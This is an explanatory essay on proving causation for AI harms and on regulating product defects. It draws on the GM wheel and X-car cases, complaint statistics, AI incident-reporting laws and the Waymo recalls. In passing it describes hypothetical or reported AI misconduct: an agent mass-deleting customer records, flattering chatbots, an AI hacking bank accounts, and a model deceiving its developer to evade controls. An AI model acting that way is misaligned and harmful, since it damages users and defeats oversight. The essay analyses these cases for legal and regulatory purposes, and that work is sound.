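Lawsuits over social media raise many of the same problems, because plaintiffs also blame a product's design for psychological harm to young people. In January 2026 TikTok settled a case just before trial, a week after Snap did, leaving Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube to face claims that they deliberately addict and harm children (Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026)). Conway cited an earlier ruling from the federal social media litigation, which had separated the platforms' design from their content much as she did.

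Someone who sues over social media usually can't point to one post as the cause. The alleged harm builds up over thousands of posts, mostly written by other users, and the claimant has to show that features such as the recommendation system caused harm that the posts alone would not have. The companies could test whether a feature can cause such harm (general causation) by changing it for a random group of users, but that wouldn't show whether it had harmed a particular claimant.

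More than 1,000 school districts have sued social media companies over the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems, which puts them in a different position from individual users. In February 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim by a district in rural Kentucky, and said she planned to hold the first jury trial later in the year (Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026)).

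A school district can use group statistics more directly because it is suing over its total costs. Suppose 600 students who use social media heavily need counselling, and reliable research shows that 500 of them would have needed it anyway. The relative risk is 1.2, so on those figures alone no student could show more than a 17% chance that social media was to blame. But the district has paid to counsel 100 extra students, and it doesn't need to know which ones they were. A health insurer could make the same argument about chatbots if researchers established that chatbot use raises the rate of illness.

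### How people divide causation between an AI and its makers

If a chatbot case reaches a jury, the verdict will depend partly on what ordinary people regard as a cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US, and cites the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as examples of the problem. Participants read a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts after dealing with a user. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much it was to blame. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

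In one experiment, with about 160 participants, the researchers varied who made the decisions:

| Story | Causal rating of the user | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose both the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 |
| User asked for money, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 |

The participants assigned causation mainly to whoever had decided on the hacking, rather than simply applying the but-for test. When the user had chosen everything, they thought the losses would have been about as likely without the user as without the AI, yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. Jurors instructed to consider only what would have happened otherwise may still judge causation by who made the decision.

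The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it. Participants rated the person in the low 80s and the AI in the mid-50s. Of the stories, this one is closest to a suicide case, because a person carries out the final act. The ratings suggest that many jurors would share the traditional legal view that a person's own choice matters most, though they might see a distressed 14-year-old as much less free to choose than a thief.

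Another experiment added the developer to the story. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company skipped tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants considered the developer an important cause in both versions, and their ratings of it did not differ significantly. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

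The experiment's result is encouraging for claimants who allege a rushed release, since people seem willing to blame the company behind the AI. However, participants were told in the story that the missing tests could have predicted the failure. A real jury would have to decide whether they could have, and the experiment can't show how carefully it would do so.

A claimant's lawyer might also reduce the blame on a user by describing the model, its memory and its safety filters as separate causes. In the story where the user had only asked for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25 when the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, even though the user's actions were the same.

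Carro and Lagnado warn that their results depend on context and may not carry over to real decisions. Their participants, who were not a mock jury, read undisputed facts about stolen money, whereas jurors would hear conflicting experts, receive a judge's instructions and argue with one another about a death. Jurors also can't order an AI to pay, so they would have to decide how much of its share of the blame to assign to the company that made it.

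Even so, the results suggest why both sides care so much about who led the conversation. OpenAI's plea of misuse resembles the story in which the user chose everything, while the Habib family's allegation that ChatGPT raised the subject unprompted resembles the one in which the AI chose everything. Participants' ratings hardly changed between the two stories in which the AI chose the hacking, so a family that could show the chatbot was the first to suggest the harmful act might not need to prove that it also raised the subject.

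## When can a regulator act on failures it cannot explain?

A court in a chatbot case has to decide what would otherwise have happened to one user. A safety regulator usually has the easier task of deciding whether a product fails too often to stay in use unchanged. American law has let regulators do this for cars since the 1960s. Two lawsuits against General Motors show when they can act without explaining the failures. In a case about broken wheels, the court held that a record of failures can be enough. In a later case about skidding, the government lost because it could not show that the skids were failures of the car.

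### Broken wheels

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. Leventhal (1975) interpreted the Act's term "defect" in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, which lawyers call *Wheels*.

The dispute began in 1968, when the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader reported an accident in which a wheel had failed on a General Motors pickup truck. About 200,000 trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years had wheels of that type. Engineers at the regulator now called NHTSA suspected a manufacturing flaw, but General Motors blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with large camper bodies. The company wrote to warn owners about overloading and offered to replace the wheels free on the about 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies. It refused to tell the other owners that their wheels were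 defective, and the government sued.

The government produced 160 sworn statements from owners, who reported 436 broken wheels. A statistician projected that it could have collected 707 statements describing 1,503 broken wheels if it had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure. The trial judge granted the government summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. He held that a large number of failures was a defect, whatever had caused them.

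Leventhal's court agreed that the government did not have to explain the failures. A finding of defect "may be based exclusively on the performance record" of a vehicle or part. The government has to show a significant number of failures that age and wear don't account for. The court then presumes that they happened in normal use, which includes misuse the manufacturer should expect. To rebut that presumption, the manufacturer has to prove that the failures resulted from gross abuse or neglect that it could not have foreseen.

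A "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial. Even the projected 1,503 broken wheels were fewer than 1 in 500 of the 810,000 that General Motors had fitted. Whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and how much the part matters to safety.

The court rejected General Motors' argument that only failures within its stated load limits should count. The company's lawyer had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". The limits were also confusing. The correct maximum weight for a loaded truck with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds, depending on the tyres, but a metal plate on every truck gave a maximum of 7,500 pounds. More than 40 of the 160 owners had believed the plate.

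But the trial judge had gone too far in treating the cause as irrelevant. A wheel that collapses under four times its specified load isn't defective, and some of the government's own statements described serious overloading. One truck had weighed 9,700 pounds with its load. The appeals court reversed the summary judgment because General Motors was entitled to try to prove gross abuse at trial. Leventhal added that the government might well win.

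The Act covers only vehicles and their equipment, so it wouldn't help the retailer. If a regulator of AI agents had the same powers, the employee's loosely worded sentence would be much like an overloaded truck. Developers know that customers write careless instructions, so a developer could not defend the update just by showing that the old sentence would have been safer. It would have to prove that an instruction to clear out anything that looks unused was far outside what it should have expected, and it seems unlikely that it could.

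In *Wheels*, the government still had to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, the same standard the retailer would have to meet in a claim for damages. But it had less to prove, because it didn't need to show why any particular wheel had broken or who had been careless.

### The cars that skidded

General Motors sold about 1.1 million of its 1980 X-cars, compact models that included the Chevrolet Citation. Drivers complained that when they braked, the rear wheels locked and the car then spun. The company recalled some versions in 1981 and 1983, and in August 1983 the government sued to make it recall all of them.

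Jackson (1987), in *United States v. General Motors Corp*, ruled for General Motors after a trial that took 113 court days. By then NHTSA had over 4,000 complaints. Twelve drivers testified, all with at least 20 years' experience, and none had had anything similar happen in another car. The government also had an internal memo in which a senior General Motors engineer asked, "How can GM put out such a system?" Starr (1988), in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, upheld the ruling.

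A broken wheel is itself evidence that something was wrong with the wheel, because sound wheels don't inevitably break during the life of a truck. But any car will skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road, and 82.5% of the reported skids had happened on wet, snowy or icy surfaces. Locking the rear wheels first was not a defect, since many manufacturers designed cars that way to shorten stopping distances. The government therefore had to prove that the X-cars skidded *prematurely*, in circumstances where a sound car would not have. The drivers could describe their skids honestly, but they could not judge how much the tyres, the slope of the road or their own steering had contributed.

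The government also argued that so many complaints about one type of car must mean something was wrong with it. Starr's court thought publicity was a better explanation. In January 1983 NHTSA had given television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. NHTSA had arranged for the car to skid on a slippery surface and had told the driver not to correct it, but did not tell the networks this. General Motors and NHTSA received more reports of skidding in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. In a sample of the complaints, 91% referred to the publicity. Before the film, the two had received 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars with the types of brakes still on the road after the recalls, or about 1 for every 5,000 cars. That was similar to the rate for models NHTSA had investigated and cleared.

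Tests also favoured General Motors. The company and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars, including 71 that had drawn complaints, and 528 cars of other makes. The X-cars were no more likely than the others to lock their rear wheels first. No test reproduced the complaints or found a mechanical cause. Starr's court said that the government didn't have to supply an engineering explanation, but that a judge could count the lack of one against a case built on circumstantial evidence. The court did not rule out that complaints could be enough.

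The government might have done better with a narrower case. Cars with manual gearboxes had drawn about 35 complaints per 100,000, and automatics about 4. Most of the manual cars had brake linings that gripped harder. According to GAO's *Department Of Transportation's Investigation Of Rear Brake Lockup Problems* (1983), an audit for Congress, NHTSA had identified those linings as the most significant cause of the problem in tests in 1981. Publicity could explain some of the difference in complaint rates, because a car magazine had criticised the manual version in 1979. General Motors had already recalled the manual cars, and at trial the government argued that the whole class was defective instead of concentrating on the versions with the most complaints. A regulator that suspects an AI model should compare its versions before making a claim about all of them.

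### Which AI failures are like broken wheels?

When an agent deletes the records of 40,000 active customers, anyone can see without a control group that it failed, just as they can see that a wheel has broken. A regulator with logs of 50 such deletions would have the kind of performance record that *Wheels* allows. The regulator would still need to know how many jobs the agent had done and how often comparable agents made the same mistake, since even a well-made agent may occasionally fail badly.

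The comparison can be simple. *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1977) concerned a steering arm in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. The company had sold six times as many replacement arms for those cars as for models from adjacent years, and on appeal it did not contest that the part was defective. It argued that the arm broke only when drivers were parking or turning at low speed, and its expert predicted less than a 1% chance of a death among the about 40,000 cars still on the road. The court still held that the sudden loss of steering was an unreasonable risk. An AI regulator could, for example, compare how often customers on each version asked for their backups to be restored.

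Flattery is more like skidding, because every chatbot sometimes agrees with a user when it shouldn't. Someone who complains about one chatbot can't know what another would have written, so a regulator would have to give several models the same conversations and have people grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose a new version endorses a plainly bad plan in 90 of 1,000 conversations, the previous version did so in 40, and rival models average 85. The update clearly made the model worse, but only about as bad as its competitors.

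On the reasoning in the X-car case, the developer would probably win. That shows a weakness in comparing products only with their rivals, because if the whole industry's chatbots flattered users dangerously, each developer could point to the others. A regulator needs a minimum standard to call a product unsafe, since comparison with rivals can show only that it is unusual. In a bulletin applying both decisions to software and self-driving cars, NHTSA (2016) says to use comparison with similar vehicles "where appropriate".

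Bad medical advice can sometimes be recognised from a single answer, but sometimes only from statistics. If a chatbot tells someone with epilepsy to stop their medicine overnight, a doctor can call the answer dangerous without seeing any statistics. If it recommends a reasonable treatment and the patient gets worse, that one outcome is little evidence that the advice was bad, because good doctors' patients sometimes get worse too.

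A regulator also has to consider what harm the remedy could cause. Jackson thought that forcing General Motors to make the front wheels lock first would lengthen stopping distances and cause other accidents, although the appeals court left that point undecided. Similarly, making a chatbot refuse medical questions would prevent some bad advice but leave some people without good advice they can't get elsewhere.

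### Learning from complaints

Drug regulators have the most experience in deciding which complaints deserve attention. Reports of adverse events can't show how often a drug causes harm, so regulators check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. This is called *disproportionality analysis*.

Suppose a regulator collected reports about AI agents in the same way:

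| | Reports of mass deletion | Reports of other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated agent | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other agents | 150 | 4,850 | 5,000 |

Mass deletions make up 15% of the reports about the updated agent (30 of 200) and 3% of the reports about other agents (150 of 5,000). The *proportional reporting ratio* is 15% divided by 3%, which is 5. The updated agent easily meets a common rule of thumb for a signal worth investigating, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a difference too large to put down to chance.

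The updated agent isn't necessarily five times as dangerous, because publicity can also raise the ratio. Suppose that 60 of its customers had lost records, and that normally only 1 in 10 would have reported it. With 6 reports of mass deletion and 170 of other problems, the share would have been 3.4% and the ratio about 1.1. If a newspaper story about the update then led half of the 60 to report their losses, there would be 30 reports and a ratio of 5, even though the agent had done nothing different. The film of the X-car probably increased reports in the same way.

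Complaints about other faults can also hide a real problem. If the update had made the agent slow as well, and 800 more customers had complained about that, mass deletions would be 30 of 1,000 reports. That is 3%, the same share as for other agents, so the signal would disappear even though just as many customers had lost their records.

Other biases are familiar from epidemiology. People may report more problems with a new product because they are watching it closely, and an agent that customers use mainly for clean-up work will have more deletions to report than one that answers e-mails. A regulator that checks thousands of combinations of product and problem will also get some false signals by chance.

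For these reasons regulators normally respond to a high ratio by reading the individual reports and looking for better data, but they sometimes act before those data arrive. In July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of intussusception, a condition in which one part of an infant's bowel slides into another and blocks it. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, so chance would have produced 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and most of the reported cases had begun within a week of a dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later studies estimated the extra risk at roughly one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

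American rules on drug labels also require a company to add a warning about a serious hazard once there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", even if nobody has proved that the drug causes it.

### What AI companies have to report

An AI regulator can't analyse incidents that nobody reports. New laws in the EU, California and New York require companies to report some incidents, but each law defines an incident partly by its cause, so a company has to judge the cause before it knows whether it must report.

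| Law | Harms or events covered | Causal link | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The AI system "directly or indirectly" led to the harm | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 (the most capable models) | Includes death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk | Loss of control "causing" the injury; harm "resulting from" the risk | 15 days |
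| New York's RAISE Act (the most capable models) | Largely follows California | Largely follows California | 72 hours |

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In draft guidelines published in September 2025, the European Commission interpreted "indirectly" to include harm to a patient whose doctor had relied on an AI system's wrong analysis of a scan.

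"Reasonable likelihood" is a sensible threshold for a report, since the provider could not usually explain the failure within 15 days. But the provider makes the first judgement about its own product. If it decides that the doctor would have made the same mistake anyway, it may conclude it has nothing to report, and the authority may never hear of the case.

Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A developer that wants to retrain a faulty model immediately would therefore be wise to keep an exact copy, which investigators would need for replays anyway.

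Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has delayed the main rules for those. The Commission's November 2025 proposal set the latest starting dates at December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, Article 73's reporting duty has little practical effect. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

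California's law has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law also covers some cases in which nobody is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer doesn't have to trace any harm to the model in those cases, but it must still identify deception, which can be just as hard without a reliable way to read the model's internal state.

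New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed earlier that year gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. This is a good way to set the deadline because a developer can't delay it by saying its investigation is unfinished.

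The retailer's loss would probably not reach a regulator under any of these laws. A database clean-up isn't one of the EU's high-risk uses, nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The EU's separate duty would apply only if the developer's model is powerful enough and deleted records count as serious harm to property. The laws may reveal a few disasters, but they won't produce the thousands of ordinary reports that disproportionality analysis needs.

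### Robotaxis and school buses

NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, already has the reports and the power to act. In its 2016 bulletin, it stated that software counts as vehicle equipment and that it can determine that a defect exists without knowing the root cause. If it knows the cause of a software hazard, it considers the software defective even if nothing has gone wrong on the road yet.

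NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025 after one of the company's driverless taxis drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already. The incident and the mileage were a good reason to look for more cases, though they could not establish a defect.

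Schools soon reported more cases, with 19 documented by the district in Austin, Texas, and six by schools in Atlanta. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had developed a fix and planned a recall. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, although a software recall mostly means an update. According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars stopping for a school bus could set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or folded in its stop sign.

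These incidents are like broken wheels. A car that passes a school bus while the bus's red lights are flashing has broken the law, whatever other cars would have done. By contrast, in January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation. A careful human driver might have hit the child too, so investigators need to know how such a driver would have approached that street at that hour.

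Waymo said it had finished updating its cars by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* explains that most of the incidents reported in the first investigation happened after 17 November. The new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and NHTSA will also use it to look for the causes of the later incidents.

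The update may have had some effect even though most of the incidents came after it. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have covered about 100 million miles in the following year, as many as in the company's whole history up to July 2025. Schools were also watching for violations by then, so the rate per mile could have fallen while the number of recorded incidents rose. But the update was meant to keep the cars stationary, and their repeated failures to stay stationary are good evidence that it was inadequate, even if it helped. NHTSA can reach that conclusion without knowing why the software still fails.

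The search for a cause can continue separately from regulatory action. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and issues recommendations, has been looking for the probable cause of the Austin incidents. NHTSA did not have to wait for the NTSB's findings before asking about a recall.

In November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

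Reports to the regulator may still leave the public without an explanation. Popa (2026) writes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that two Teslas using driver-assistance software were stationary in live traffic lanes when they were involved in fatal crashes, and that Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. Outside researchers can count such crashes but can't check the company's account of them.

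At the other extreme, a member of the public can start the process with very little evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla's robotaxis that linked to three videos and mentioned no crashes. NHTSA agreed to evaluate the petition, which commits it only to deciding whether to investigate an estimated 1,000 cars.

### Should a recall need less proof than damages?

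The main argument for a lower standard of proof is that a mistaken warning or recall does less harm than failing to act on a real danger. When a court awards damages, wrongly granting $2 million is about as bad as wrongly refusing it, so a threshold just above 50% makes sense. A regulator should instead set its threshold by comparing the harm each kind of mistake would do.

Suppose a regulator suspects that the update to the retailer's agent is defective. A measure is worth taking if the chance of a defect is greater than the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the update were defective.

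| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented if the update is defective | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn customers | $0.5 million | $5 million | 10% |
| Block bulk deletions for a month | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |
| Withdraw the update for a month | $7 million | $10 million | 70% |

On these invented figures, the regulator should warn customers even on a suspicion too weak to win any lawsuit. But it would need stronger evidence than a civil court requires to justify withdrawing the update, and it would have little reason to withdraw it when blocking bulk deletions prevents the same loss for less. People who argue for a lower standard for all preventive action overlook how much the cost varies between measures.

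Delay is another reason not to insist on full proof. GAO found that NHTSA took 37 months to reach its first finding of a defect in the X-cars, and that in the first 13 months it did little more than send General Motors one letter. Poor administration, not a search for certainty, caused most of the delay. But a developer may replace an AI model several times in 37 months, so a regulator that waits for conclusive evidence may act on a version nobody uses anymore.

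There are good arguments against acting on unexplained failures. False alarms can change the evidence, as the X-car film did, and customers who receive many mistaken warnings will ignore the accurate ones. Even an accurate warning may not achieve much. Leventhal cites figures showing that about 75% of owners responded to recalls when the manufacturer paid for the repair, but only 7.6% did in one case where General Motors refused to pay. Withdrawing software can also do harm if the new version fixed a security flaw or stopped a chatbot from encouraging suicide. The people who benefit from an update don't know that they do, and are unlikely to complain to the regulator about losing it.

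A finding made on weak evidence may also influence later lawsuits, especially in the EU, where courts assessing a defect must take recalls into account. If a regulator withdrew the update because there was a 30% chance it was faulty, a judge might give the withdrawal more weight than that evidence deserves. Developers would then resist even sensible precautions. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the evidence and stating how sure it was, so that the judge could see it had acted on a suspicion.

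American car law deals with some of these objections by separating the warning from the repair. Since 1974 the regulator has been able to order a provisional notice to owners while a manufacturer contests a defect in court, but the manufacturer doesn't have to pay for repairs until it loses. A similar rule for AI could let a regulator block bulk deletions for 30 days on reasonable suspicion, but require the regulator to prove a defect to extend the block. The developer would have to preserve both versions and give the regulator access to them during the block. For a failure as frequent as the retailer's, 30 days would be more than enough to run the replays.
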